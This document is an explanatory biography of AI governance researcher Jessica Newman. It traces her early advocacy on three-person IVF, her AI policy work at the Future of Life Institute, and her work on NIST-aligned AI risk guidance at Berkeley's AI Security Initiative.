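# Jessica Newman's career in technology policy, from bioethics to the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's AI Security Initiative

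## Who is Jessica Newman, and what did she work on before AI?

Jessica Newman is an American researcher in AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company rules and norms that shape how people build and use AI. She worked on AI policy for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, and later directed the AI Security Initiative, a programme on AI risk and global security at the University of California, Berkeley. She came to AI from bioethics. For about three years she wrote for a human genetics advocacy organisation, mostly about a fertility technique with effects that some of the resulting children could pass on to their own children.

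Newman has published under three names, so anyone who searches for only one will miss a good part of her work. Her writing on genetics appeared under Jessica Cussins. New America, a Washington think tank, lists her as Jessica Cussins Newman, and her author page at Tech Policy Press uses Jessica Newman. The OECD's AI policy site has Jessica Cussins in the heading and Jessica Cussins Newman in the text below it.

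Her posts run roughly as follows:

- 2012 to 2015: project associate at the Center for Genetics and Society in Berkeley. These years are an estimate from the dates of her blog posts there.
- 2016–17: student fellow in international and global affairs at Harvard's Belfer Center.
- Years unknown: research positions at Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society and at the Institute for the Future.
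- Later, start years also missing from her profiles: AI policy specialist at FLI, overlapping with a research fellowship at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), which houses the AI Security Initiative.
- Until 2026 at the latest: director of the AI Security Initiative.

The end date of Newman's last post is an inference. Berkeley advertised for a director on Mediabistro, with a first review of applications on 17 March 2026, and by August 2026 Nada Madkour was describing herself as the director. Profiles that still call Newman the director, including CNAS's *Jessica Newman*, are out of date.

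The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) gives the fullest account of her education. She earned a bachelor's degree in anthropology at Berkeley and a master's in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, concentrating in science and technology policy and international and global affairs. An early profile, Rewire News Group's *Jessica Cussins*, gives her first degree as anthropology and peace and conflict studies, but later profiles mention only anthropology. Her master's thesis, "Designing Biomedical Partnership: Collective Futures in Big Data and Predictive Health", won highest distinction honours. Judging by its title, it stayed with her earlier biomedical subject but turned to data and prediction. Neither CNAS nor New America dates the degrees, though the Belfer fellowship places her at Harvard in 2016–17.

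### The Center for Genetics and Society

The Center is a non-profit that presses for public oversight of human genetic and reproductive technologies. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Jessica Cussins* calls it an "information and public affairs organization", but its staff campaigned as well as reported, so Newman's work there is best read as advocacy. New America credits her with 18 articles and more than 130 blog posts on emerging technologies. The Center's index, *3-Person IVF*, lists 29 posts by her on that subject between November 2012 and August 2016. She wrote one of them with a colleague and the last two as a guest contributor.

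"Three-person IVF" is one of several names for mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria are small structures outside the cell's nucleus that supply the cell's energy. They carry their own DNA, 37 genes in all, which a mother passes to her children through the egg. Faults in this DNA can cause severe disease and early death, as the British health service's Genomics Education Programme explained in *The first 'three-parent baby'* (2016). Mitochondrial replacement is meant to let a woman with faulty mitochondria have a child who is still mostly related to her. In *Germline Modification and Policymaking* (2018), Cussins and Lowthorp describe two versions.

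In maternal spindle transfer, the clinic removes the nucleus from a donor's egg, replaces it with the intending mother's nucleus, and then fertilises the egg. In pronuclear transfer, the clinic fertilises both eggs first and makes the swap afterwards. Either way, the embryo has nuclear DNA from the two parents and mitochondrial DNA from the donor, except for a few of the mother's mitochondria that are carried over with her nucleus.

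The change reaches every cell of the child, including the eggs if the child is a girl. She will pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children, and her daughters will pass them on to theirs, but a boy will not pass them on. The procedure is therefore a form of germline modification, a genetic change to eggs, sperm or embryos that later generations can inherit, though a clinic could in principle stop it after one generation. A US expert committee reached this conclusion in 2016 and, as Loike and Reame note in *Ethical Considerations of "Three-Parent" Babies*, wanted the technique limited to male embryos.

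### The case she made in 2013 and 2014

Newman set out her objections in *A Former IVF Baby on "Three-Parent IVF"*, published on HuffPost's contributor platform in October 2013. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had planned a public meeting on the technique for the same week, but had just postponed it because of a government shutdown. Newman began with her own birth by IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, to make clear that she did not oppose fertility medicine in general.

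Much of the essay is about safety. The procedure needs eggs from at least two women, and research teams had used many of them (106 in one study at Oregon Health and Science University). Extracting eggs is painful and carries health risks. For the risks to children, Newman relied on biologists, three of whom had warned in *Science* that nuclear and mitochondrial genes work in close coordination, which a donor's mitochondria might disrupt. Paul Knoepfler, a stem-cell biologist, feared defects that would become apparent only in a living person. Newman then asked what benefit the procedure offered in return for the risk. Clinics could already screen IVF embryos and implant one with a high chance of being healthy (preimplantation genetic diagnosis, or PGD), and couples could also use a donated egg or adopt.

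Her other argument, which trial data could not settle, was about precedent. She wrote that more than 40 countries prohibited inheritable genetic modification, and that a regulator that approved one technique for one purpose would find it hard to refuse the next. Unlike gene therapy, which alters one consenting patient, a germline change alters descendants who cannot consent. She wanted policy to distinguish helpful from harmful uses of reproductive technology, and she quoted approvingly a proposal that only a body representing everyone on Earth should decide whether to alter the species.

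The essay overstates in places. It presents the changes as heritable without mentioning that sons do not pass them on. It also gives a higher count of countries than the one she and Lowthorp used five years later (29 with an explicit ban and ten with some restrictions). And it omits the animal result most favourable to the other side, the seemingly healthy rhesus monkeys that The Scientist had described that month in *FDA Considers Three-Parent IVF*.

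The FDA rescheduled its meeting on mitochondrial replacement for 25 and 26 February 2014. Newman had announced it in *FDA Meeting on Mitochondrial Replacement Rescheduled* (2014) as the agency's first public meeting on whether a form of inheritable human modification was feasible or desirable. But Scientific American reported in *Making Babies with 3 Genetic Parents Gets FDA Hearing* that the committee would discuss the science and not the ethics. A week before the meeting, the Center published an open letter, *FDA Mitochondrial Transfer Letter Signatories* (2014), which asked the committee not to permit any trials.

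Her report on the two days, *Litany of Unknowns Surface at FDA Meeting on Germline Mitochondrial Techniques* (2014), is more useful than the essay because much of it covers other people's reasoning. Douglas Diekema, who headed an ethics review board, wanted larger animal studies with longer follow-up before he could approve anything. Steven Goldman thought mitochondrial diseases vary so much that a trial might be impossible to interpret. Timothy Cripe argued for a high standard because the procedure doesn't treat anyone who is sick. David Keefe brought up thalidomide and DES, two drugs that harmed the children of women who took them in pregnancy, and wanted infertility "taken off the table" as a reason for using the technique. Sharon Reeder, who has mitochondrial disease, hoped for more research on treatment for people who already have it.

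Evan Snyder, the chair, summed up the committee's sense that neither the animal nor the laboratory data yet justified trials in humans. Newman recorded that some members seemed to favour trials. She also reported that none of the seven members of the public who spoke supported the techniques. This is weak evidence of public opinion, since the speakers had volunteered and one was the Center's own executive director.

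A week later, in *What We Know About Three-Parent In Vitro Fertilization* (2014), she concluded from the meeting that anyone who wants to use such a power has to show that the technique works, is safe and has no better alternative.

Britain's Parliament legalised mitochondrial replacement in February 2015, becoming the first legislature to allow any form of human germline modification. In the United States, the FDA took the ethical questions to the Institute of Medicine. Brennan reported in *Expert Committee* (2016) that the institute's committee would have allowed trials under certain conditions. Congress had meanwhile barred the FDA from considering applications for such trials.

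### The 2018 paper with Leah Lowthorp

By 2018, the pressing question was what the British decision might lead regulators to allow next. CRISPR, a tool for cutting and rewriting DNA at chosen points, had made it practical to edit the nuclear genes of embryos, and some scholars were treating mitochondrial replacement as a guide for regulating such edits. Newman and Lowthorp, who had also covered the subject for the Center, argued in *The New Bioethics* that nobody should copy the British process.

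The two authors grant that the techniques differ. Mitochondrial replacement puts intact sets of DNA into a new combination, while gene editing rewrites the nuclear sequence itself. Their complaint is about how Britain got to yes. They prefer the term "nuclear genome transfer", because the thing that moves between eggs is a nucleus, and they hold that friendlier names such as "mitochondrial donation" helped to sell the policy. They go on to list six claims that they think misled the public:

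1. The technique saves lives. It treats no existing patient, they answer, and creates a new person instead.
2. Mitochondria are only the cell's batteries. Studies link their genes to ageing, metabolism and cognition, and in mice a mismatch with the nuclear DNA raised oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells.
3. It is the only or best route to a healthy, related child. PGD is safer and will serve many of the same women.
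4. The need is urgent. The British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), once put mitochondrial disease at one child in 200. That is roughly the share of people with a mutation in their mitochondrial DNA; about one in 5,000 has the disease, and most of those cases come from nuclear genes, which the technique leaves alone.
5. It is not genetic modification. The government could maintain this only by redefining the term to cover nuclear DNA alone.
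6. The British public broadly supported it. In the open part of the HFEA's consultation, most of the 1,800 participants disagreed.

The fourth and fifth points are the strongest, because anyone can check them and they concern what officials told the public. The first is closer to a dispute over wording, since a procedure that leads to a healthy child instead of a sick one may be worth having even if it cures nobody. On the sixth, the HFEA had a fair statistical reason to discount the open responses, since anyone could send one in, but the claim of "broad support" then depends on the other strands of the consultation. Cussins and Lowthorp also cite a poll of 2,040 adults that ComRes ran for the campaign group CARE.

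There was little evidence on the third point. The HFEA limited the treatment to women for whom PGD would probably not work because they were unlikely to have any suitable embryo. Cussins and Lowthorp concede that nobody knew how many such women there were.

Their most specific safety worry is reversion. The few maternal mitochondria that cross with the nucleus can multiply faster than the donor's and take over, so the disease might return in a child whose embryo seemed almost free of them. Scientists had observed this takeover in a 2016 laboratory study, and one of them, Dieter Egli, thought it was reason enough to postpone clinical use. The HFEA's reviewers disagreed, and the regulator approved treatment within six months.

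The procedure is linked to gene editing mainly through the people who worked on it. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, carried it out in Mexico to avoid US rules, and the child was born in April 2016. He then founded a company to sell the technique to older women with fertility problems and talked of adding gene editing so that parents could choose eye colour. He told a reporter, "Everything we do is a step toward designer babies." Shoukhrat Mitalipov, who had developed spindle transfer in Oregon, asked the FDA in 2015 to let him test it against age-related infertility, and in 2017 his team edited human embryos with CRISPR. A clinic in Ukraine also used nuclear transfer for infertility, and the first child born there was a girl.

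This evidence of where some developers wanted to go is hard to dismiss. It is weaker as a case against the British law, since none of these doctors was working under it. Cussins and Lowthorp partly concede this when they write that very limited use need not undo the wider agreement against altering descendants.

### The supporters' reply, and the British births

Supporters think this framing is wrong. *Mitohype*, a 2014 PLOS blog post, argues that replacing 37 genes no more creates a third parent than changing 37 words in a long article creates a co-author. *Time to Revisit the Prohibition on So-Called "Three-Parent IVF"* (2019), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, says the technique cannot produce designer babies because nuclear DNA shapes looks and intelligence. It also treats the safety worry as a reason to hold trials, since they are meant to limit risk while doctors learn.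 Farahany's *FDA considers controversial fertility procedure. What's at stake?* (2014) had made a similar case for small studies on behalf of the thousands of women with mitochondrial disorders.

The supporters are right that nobody can pick a child's eye colour by swapping mitochondria, but this doesn't quite address Newman's fear, which was about what clinics would offer once the limits had been loosened. Loike and Reame strengthen her case when they count possible use against infertility as a further reason to approve the technique, since this is the wider use she had warned about.

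In 2025, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Aggregated News* reported that 22 women had undergone pronuclear transfer in Newcastle under the regulated British programme, and that eight children had been born, aged from six months to a little over two years. *Three-Parent IVF* (2025), published by Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, called the births a milestone and put the donor's share of the DNA at about 0.1%. The births show that the method can produce living children under medical supervision, which had not been shown in 2014.

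They show much less about safety. Even if none of the eight children has a particular defect, its true rate could be as high as 31%, because at that rate all eight would be unaffected about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). None of the children is old enough to have developed a disease that appears later in life, and any effect on a daughter's own children is decades away.

Meanwhile, three-person IVF has spread outside such programmes. In November 2026, Emma McDonald Kennedy, writing for the Center, described an investigation by the health news site STAT that found clinics in countries without regulation routinely offering the procedure to foreign patients. She added that fertility doctors have long promoted it for uses well beyond mitochondrial disease. It remains prohibited in the United States.

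## What did she do at the Future of Life Institute?

Newman had joined the Future of Life Institute by May 2018, when one of its newsletters mentioned her among its staff, and she still worked there in January 2019. She also held her Berkeley fellowship for at least part of that time.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was a small organisation with some very well-known supporters. Its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) shows a core team of about half a dozen people, including Newman, and spending of $3 million, all from donations. Most of the money went on research grants. Elon Musk had given $2 million, which FLI divided among ten projects on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work. FLI also campaigned against autonomous weapons, and by early 2019 more than 240 organisations and 3,100 people had signed its pledge not to help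 build them. Newman's colleague Ariel Conn took that campaign to the United Nations, while Newman worked on AI policy more generally.

In August 2018, FLI called her "AI Policy Specialist" on its podcast and "AI Policy Lead" in a public statement. Her own slides from the following January and Stanford HAI's *Jessica Cussins Newman* both use "Specialist", so "Lead" was probably a loose description rather than a promotion. She also took part in a working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI at the Partnership on AI, which brings technology companies together with researchers and non-profits.

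### The AI policy resource

Her most substantial product at FLI was an online guide to what governments were doing about AI. Kumar (2018), in *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter*, announced it without naming an author, and a month later Kumar (2018), in *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter*, credited Newman with compiling it. She described its three parts herself in the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast episode from that August:

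- A map of government strategies, covering 27 countries and six international initiatives.
- A list of 14 policy challenges, such as technological unemployment, surveillance and online political manipulation. Each one linked to principles and recommendations that other people had already proposed, so that a policymaker could go straight from a problem to some possible answers.
- Reading lists in seven categories, with dozens of papers, reports and articles on subjects from general AI policy to existential risk.

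Newman called the map "more of an empirical exercise". She was recording how countries framed the subject, and in most cases found strategies and frameworks but no concrete policies yet. She updated the guide regularly and hoped it would encourage governments to be open with one another and cooperate.

It is hard to say how much difference the guide made. Allan Dafoe, the other guest on the podcast, recommended it warmly, but FLI had just awarded his research programme $276,000, one of the two largest grants of that year's round. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, also cites it, though Newman was one of the ten authors. The paper describes the guide as covering "more than 22 countries", which suggests that she was still adding to it over the summer.

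A guide of this kind is also limited because it collects what governments announce. The white paper warns readers of this, noting that China's published rules on personal data looked encouraging, but that observers widely assumed the Chinese state collected a great deal of information on its citizens anyway.

### California and the Asilomar AI Principles

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 non-binding statements about how people should develop AI. They came out of a conference that FLI organised at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The conference had 146 participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018). Five principles concern research, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thirteen concern ethics and values, such as privacy, human control over decisions and the avoidance of an arms race in autonomous weapons.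 The other five concern longer-term issues, and include strict controls on AI systems that can improve or copy themselves and the principle that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should benefit all of humanity rather than one state or organisation.

Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California Assembly, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215) in support of the principles on 5 April 2018. He told the news site Techwire that legislators had considered AI only in a "limited and narrow way" and that he was using the resolution to start a broader conversation (Nick-Kearney, *Kiley*).

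The resolution met no resistance. The Assembly adopted it on 25 June, the Senate Judiciary Committee backed it 5–0 on 14 August, the full Senate adopted it 39–0 on 30 August, and the Secretary of State filed it on 7 September, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018). Kiley's party was in the minority, but LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) lists more than 50 Democrats among the 73 sponsors.

The resolution passed easily in part because it required almost nothing of anyone. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reprints all 23 principles and "expresses its support" for them as guiding values for AI development and public policy. It does not require companies to change their products or give any agency new powers. The only person it requires to act is the Assembly's chief clerk, who has to send copies to Kiley.

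The Future of Life Institute's annual report calls California's endorsement of the Asilomar AI Principles a "new law". But the institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), published the day after the Senate vote, acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". The California Senate Judiciary Committee later described them as "aspirational rather than prescriptive".

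Newman's part in this is only partly clear. FLI wrote in its annual report that it had worked with Kiley to develop the resolution, while Techwire credited Kiley with drafting it. Both accounts can be true, since the principles make up most of the text. Neither mentions Newman, and the earliest record of her at FLI is from the month after Kiley introduced the measure.

She testified for FLI before a State Senate committee in Sacramento in August 2018. Kumar records this but doesn't name the measure. CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) shows that the Senate Judiciary Committee discussed that resolution on 14 August, so she very probably spoke at that meeting.

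In FLI's statement, she called for new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics", meaning the pressure on rival developers to put speed ahead of safety. She thought California's support would help policymakers and AI researchers agree on shared values, and she encouraged other governments to endorse the principles too.

California did not pass a second such resolution. In June 2023 Assembly member Hoover introduced ACR 96, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) called "virtually identical" to the earlier one. The committee recorded no organisation for or against it, so even FLI had not registered its support. The Assembly adopted it 74–0 that August and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, where it stopped, and CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) gives its status as "Failed".

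This was probably because senators had little reason to spend time on a second statement of support, not because they rejected the principles, since nobody had voted against ACR 96. By then, other members were proposing AI bills that imposed real duties, such as one that would have required the state to list all the high-risk automated decision systems it used.

There is also some dispute about whose values the principles express. On the podcast, Newman said FLI arrived at them through "a very consultative process" that kept only statements with broad agreement. But the people consulted were AI researchers, economists, lawyers, ethicists and philosophers. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) place the principles among the "industry-driven principles" of the past decade and use the history of biotechnology to show their limits. Newman's 2013 essay raised a similar objection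 about who should decide whether to alter the human species.

### Her views on AI policy in 2018

The August 2018 podcast is the fullest record of what Newman thought about AI policy at this time. Conn presented it, and Dafoe, who directed the Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed slightly with Newman.

They began by defining policy and governance. Newman considered policy the more operational term, usually meaning direct action by a government. She thought governance was broader because it also includes industry norms and principles, though she saw no firm boundary between the two. Dafoe defined governance more broadly still, including things that nobody designs, such as public opinion, so regulation was only a small part of it.

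"I don't think we should be scared of regulation," Newman said, citing the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as an example of rules already in place. Dafoe was more cautious. He agreed that regulation is sometimes essential for safety or where markets fail. But he said it is hard to predict the next generation of a technology and harder still to predict its effects, so legislators may write rules for a version of AI that is out of date by the time the rules take effect.

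He wanted towns to try different rules where the side effects of AI stay local, so that everyone could learn which ones work. But he thought most of the effects would cross borders, and governments would then have to negotiate common rules with more at stake and much less room for trial and error.

Newman objected to the premise that technology moves first and policy follows. She argued that AI research is a human activity that takes place in institutions with their own power structures, and that the people who design a system make political and ethical choices "from the get-go". She therefore thought policy and ethics should be part of the design work. To that end, she wanted technologists and policymakers to communicate better and to include social scientists in the conversation.

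Dafoe said he agreed, but her point doesn't solve the problem he raised. Designers who think about ethics early may well build better systems, but legislatures still need time to write rules for those who don't. Her argument is a better answer to the fatalism in the usual complaint that governments are slow, because designers can act before any law exists.

They agreed more about public trust. Dafoe held that companies and countries that lose it will find AI harder to develop, partly because many services depend on users being willing to share their data. Newman added that governments can't take trust in their own policies for granted either. Her model was France, which had spent a year on its national strategy, AI for Humanity, conducting hundreds of interviews and consulting members of the public as well as industry. She expected a policy made this way to last longer. She contrasted France's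 wish for a strong state role with the United States, where President Trump wanted to remove regulatory barriers and the newest initiatives were about defence.

One year of consultation in one country is weak evidence that the method builds trust, and in August 2018 it was too early to know whether the French strategy would last. The method also sets a higher standard than the Asilomar process met.

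Newman called norms an important first step towards a culture of trust, but said that monitoring and accountability had to follow, or the norms might end up "disappearing into the ether". That same month, she welcomed California's endorsement of the Asilomar AI Principles, which came with no monitoring. The two positions are consistent if the resolution was only meant as a beginning. By her own test, though, it was unfinished, and the failure of ACR 96 suggests that the legislature was in no hurry to build on it in that form.

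Dafoe praised Alphabet, Google's parent, for its careful work on self-driving cars and its support for research on fairness and transparency. He wanted a strong norm that the firms profiting most from AI should set an example. Newman agreed that some were doing so and pointed out that employees could push them. After staff protested against Project Maven, a US military AI project, Google published ethics principles and said it would not renew the contract.

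She noticed that a handful of companies were responsible for most of the major advances, and that their ethics principles, taken together, left some issues out. She wanted governments, universities and non-profits to point out the gaps and hold the companies to account. This is one of her better arguments, because anyone can check for gaps by comparing the documents, and companies have little incentive to list their own omissions.

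Near the end she raised two tools that governments have besides regulation. They can decide which AI research to fund, which affects the kinds of systems people build, and as large customers they can set standards for any AI they buy. Neither tool needs a law that binds the whole industry, so both avoid some of the delay that worried Dafoe. But procurement standards apply only to firms that want to sell to the government.

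### Two meetings about AGI

On the podcast, Newman mostly discussed AI that already existed or soon would. FLI was at least as interested in AGI, and she took part in two meetings about it.

The first meeting was in San Francisco on 7 June 2018. *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) lists Newman and her colleague Richard Mallah among the attendees. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that works on emerging technologies, organised the meeting, and about 50 people from AI safety groups, companies and universities took part. They discussed how rival powers, above all the United States and China, might coordinate on the way to AGI. Allison Duettmann of Foresight was the lead author of the white paper that followed, so it can't be taken as a statement of Newman's own views. Her influence is most likely in its survey of national AI strategies, which covers the same ground as her guide for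 FLI.

Duettmann and colleagues argue that coordination gives developers more time to work on security, ethics, and making AI systems do what people want. But they expect a race for AGI to be harder to manage than the nuclear arms race or the space race. Hardly anyone wants a nuclear war for its own sake, whereas AGI offers the prospect of large profits. Bombs and rockets were so expensive that only governments could compete at first, while the cost of developing AI was falling. Satellites can also spot a launch site or a large nuclear plant, but dangerous AI research may look just like harmless research. The points about cost and monitoring depend on how much computing hardware AGI would need, which they acknowledge they didn't know.

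They recommend that countries start by cooperating on concrete issues where less is at stake, to build some trust and working arrangements before the hard cases arise. They doubt that Western governments can lead the effort. As an alternative, they consider having researchers and companies adopt informal safety norms, which states could later turn into enforceable rules. But they concede that social pressure alone is probably too weak for AGI, where there may be no chance to learn from a mistake. Newman's remarks on the podcast about monitoring and accountability point to the same weakness.

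The other meeting was an FLI strategy workshop, probably part of the Beneficial AGI conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2019. Newman summarised it in a short set of slides, Cussins's *Strategy Workshop Summary*. Participants worked through scenarios, including what advice to give "Bob", the head of a company trying to build AGI. They also acted out probable, possible and surprising futures. People who played apparently powerful figures complained that they had too few tools. Poor coordination, sometimes within a single group, also made it hard to act decisively. Channels for monitoring and communication gave them more control.

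A role-play among people who already worry about AGI is useful for producing ideas, but it can't show how real leaders would behave. Newman's slides list ten ideas. Some are close to her own work, such as building on what AI policies around the world have in common and looking for early policy successes that would carry over to more advanced systems. Others are more exotic, including anonymous markets for whistleblowing and a system of private regulators. The slides don't rank the ideas or assign anyone to carry them out. Newman's last theme was that reaching AGI safely would take "some degree of institutional change", but she did not specify which institutions.

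## What did she do as director of Berkeley's AI Security Initiative?

At Berkeley, Newman worked on how to turn statements of principle about AI into steps that developers can follow and outsiders can check, a problem she had raised at FLI. She first studied what governments and companies were doing about it, and later helped write guidance herself.

The AI Security Initiative is part of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at Berkeley's School of Information. UC Berkeley's 2026 advertisement for the director's post, *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)*, dates the initiative's launch to 2019. Newman seems to have started at CLTC as a research fellow, which is how Stanford HAI lists her. An undated profile on the OECD's AI policy site lists her as the initiative's "Program Lead" while she was still working for FLI. Her title was "Program Director" by the time of CLTC's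 *2022 Annual Report*, and later profiles shorten it to "Director". None of these sources calls her the initiative's founder.

According to the job advertisement, the director spends about a quarter of the time running the programme, another quarter on research and a fifth on raising money. The rest goes on supervising researchers, working with standards bodies and organising events.

The initiative uses "AI security" more broadly than to mean protecting AI systems from attackers, as the term often does. Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* describes research on how weaknesses in AI systems could affect global security through automated cyberattacks, disinformation or new forms of warfare. By 2022 CLTC also included fairness and ethics. The 2026 advertisement adds "the structures of power" in which AI technologies operate, similar to an argument Newman made on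 FLI's podcast in 2018. This broad definition lets one small team work on almost any harm from AI, but it no longer separates security from AI risk in general.

### From national strategies to company practice

An early report, "Toward AI Security: Global Aspirations for a More Resilient Future", continued her work on national strategies. She set out a framework for AI security and analysed the policies of ten countries, far fewer than her guide for FLI covered. According to Digital Watch, the report found significant gaps in those policies and opportunities for all ten countries to cooperate.

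She then studied what happens after an institution adopts AI principles. In "Decision Points in AI Governance", published by May 2020, she observed that dozens of groups had issued such principles since 2016. The Asilomar AI Principles were among the early ones. In her abstract, reprinted in *Operationalising AI ethics* (2020), she wrote that there was a strong sense of "what" is needed but a lack of attention to "how" institutions can do it. *Research summary* (Wright, 2020) describes her three case studies.

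The first was Microsoft's AETHER committee, which advised the company on AI ethics through seven working groups. Any employee could bring it a concern through a service called Ask-AETHER, and the committee sent reports to senior management. Newman welcomed both the service and the involvement of executives. But in 2019 Microsoft won a $10 billion contract to rebuild the US Defense Department's cloud computing system. The company told critics that its principles allowed military work if the system was safe, reliable and accountable. AETHER published no objection, although it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year. Outsiders could not tell whether the committee had changed any decision.

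Her second case was OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which the company released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. A staged release gives policymakers and the public time to prepare, but it also delays useful applications. Once the model was out, a doctor at Imperial College London needed only 24 hours to adapt it to write scientific abstracts. Holding back the full model also made it harder for independent researchers to test it and find out whether the fears were justified.

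The last case was the set of AI principles that 42 countries endorsed through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in May 2019. Newman valued such wide agreement but expected countries to apply the principles differently, depending on their culture, infrastructure and economies. The OECD's new AI observatory could help them compare what they were doing.

In all three cases, the people who adopted the rules also decided how closely to follow them. AETHER could advise Microsoft's executives but not overrule them, OpenAI set its own release schedule, and each government interpreted the OECD principles for itself. More detailed guidance can make it easier to notice when an institution falls short, but the institution still decides how far to comply.

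### The taxonomy of trustworthiness

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies and decide who is responsible for what.
- **Map:** identify the risks of a system in the setting where people will use it.
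- **Measure:** assess how trustworthy the system is.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to reduce, avoid or accept.

The framework also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as "safe", "privacy-enhanced" and "secure and resilient". These are too general to guide an engineer's daily work. Newman's "A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence", published the same month, breaks them down into more specific properties and sorts these by stage of the AI lifecycle, from planning to use. Knowledgespeak reports that she spent a year on it, drawing on papers, policy documents, interviews and an expert workshop in July 2022. She also linked the properties to standards from the OECD and European bodies.

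Security shows how the approach works. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, cite her taxonomy when they translate "secure and resilient" into practices such as testing a system in unfamiliar environments and protecting it against attack. Together with the team's earlier guidance, this gives a developer something to do at each stage:

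1. **Planning (Map).** List the ways in which someone could attack the system or use it to attack others.
2. **Data and training (Measure).** Keep track of the risk that someone has "poisoned" the training data, meaning planted examples that corrupt the model, even if nobody can measure that risk yet.
3. **Testing (Measure).** Have a "red team" try to break the system, and record how well it holds up.
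4. **Release (Manage).** Decide whether to go ahead, and consider giving access in stages.
5. **Operation (Manage).** Watch for failures and be ready to switch the system off.

Govern applies throughout. It includes a policy that encourages outside researchers to look for vulnerabilities and report them responsibly.

This layout makes omissions easy to spot. For example, a company might test thoroughly before release but have nobody to deal with a weakness that an outsider finds a month later. But none of these steps specifies how secure a model has to be. Security can also conflict with transparency, another of NIST's characteristics, because publishing every known weakness would help attackers. The 2025 profile lets developers leave such details out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them.

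### Guidance on catastrophic risks

Newman also worked with Anthony Barrett, a risk specialist at CLTC, on guidance for managing catastrophic risks from AI. NIST had acknowledged these risks but said little about them, treating them mainly as a challenge for its framework, and it wanted guidance that people could act on. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) assumes that NIST lacked the resources to write such guidance in depth, and offers a draft of some. The other two authors were Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, who directed the CITRIS Policy Lab, a University of California technology policy group.

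They covered four subjects: unintended uses and misuse, catastrophic risks, human rights, and the reporting of risks and incidents. They told developers to look beyond the most likely scenarios and not to ignore a severe one just because they couldn't estimate its probability. To persuade companies used to considering only their own losses, they argued that harm to society can also hurt a company through lost sales, a damaged reputation or legal liability.

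To rate possible harms, they adapted NIST's five-step scale for information security, which runs from "very low" to "very high". They added factors that could make an AI failure catastrophic for society. One is correlated failure. If hospitals, banks and power companies all build on the same model, a single flaw could affect them all at once. Others are bias that affects a large part of the population, badly specified goals, and AI that helps improve the most advanced AI systems.

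The borrowed scale does not work well for disasters of this size. It rates one severe or catastrophic effect as "high" and several as "very high", whether they fall on a company or on society. Read literally, it would rate a crippling breakdown plus a major financial loss at one company above a single catastrophe for the whole country. The added factors are more useful because they direct attention to the right kind of harm. But one of them is simply being an advanced general-purpose model, so they do little to distinguish one leading model from another.

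The UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity credits Newman, Barrett and their colleagues with strengthening how the NIST framework addresses human rights, bias and inequality. This is the centre's own assessment, and NIST took comments from many organisations.

### The profile for general-purpose AI

The 2022 guidance also proposed a separate supplement to the NIST framework, called a "profile", for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many different tasks. The Berkeley team wrote the profile itself. More than 100 people contributed comments before the first version came out in 2023. Version 1.1, which CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls the first annual update, followed in January 2025. Newman was the second of its eight authors.

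The profile is for the companies that build the largest models. It also applies to models that a company keeps for its own staff, since anyone with access might misuse them. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to do at least the following:

1. Go through the other eight steps before each major decision to develop or release a model.
2. Take responsibility for the risks they are best placed to assess and manage.
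3. Set limits on the risk they will tolerate.
4. Identify foreseeable uses and misuses, such as help with making weapons.
5. Ask whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm.
6. Use red teams to look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses.
7. Track important risks that they can't yet measure.
8. Reduce risks throughout the model's life, for example through independent audits and gradual increases in scale.
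9. Report risks to users, regulators, affected communities and the companies that build on the model.

The second step matters because a business that builds an app on someone else's model can't inspect how the developer trained it. Without such a rule, the business and the developer could each leave the problem to the other.

The profile is stricter about open-weights models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, because a developer can't recall or shut down copies that other people are running. Barrett and colleagues therefore want developers to offer controlled access first, and to release the weights only once they are confident the risks are under control. Barrett and colleagues admit that it would be especially hard to establish this level of control for the most capable models. Newman's GPT-2 case study had shown that outsiders find it harder to examine a model they can't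 download, and the group tries to make up for this with other forms of access and transparency.

The team tested the first version on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They rated how far each developer had carried out each step as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" when they couldn't find enough information (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, 2023).

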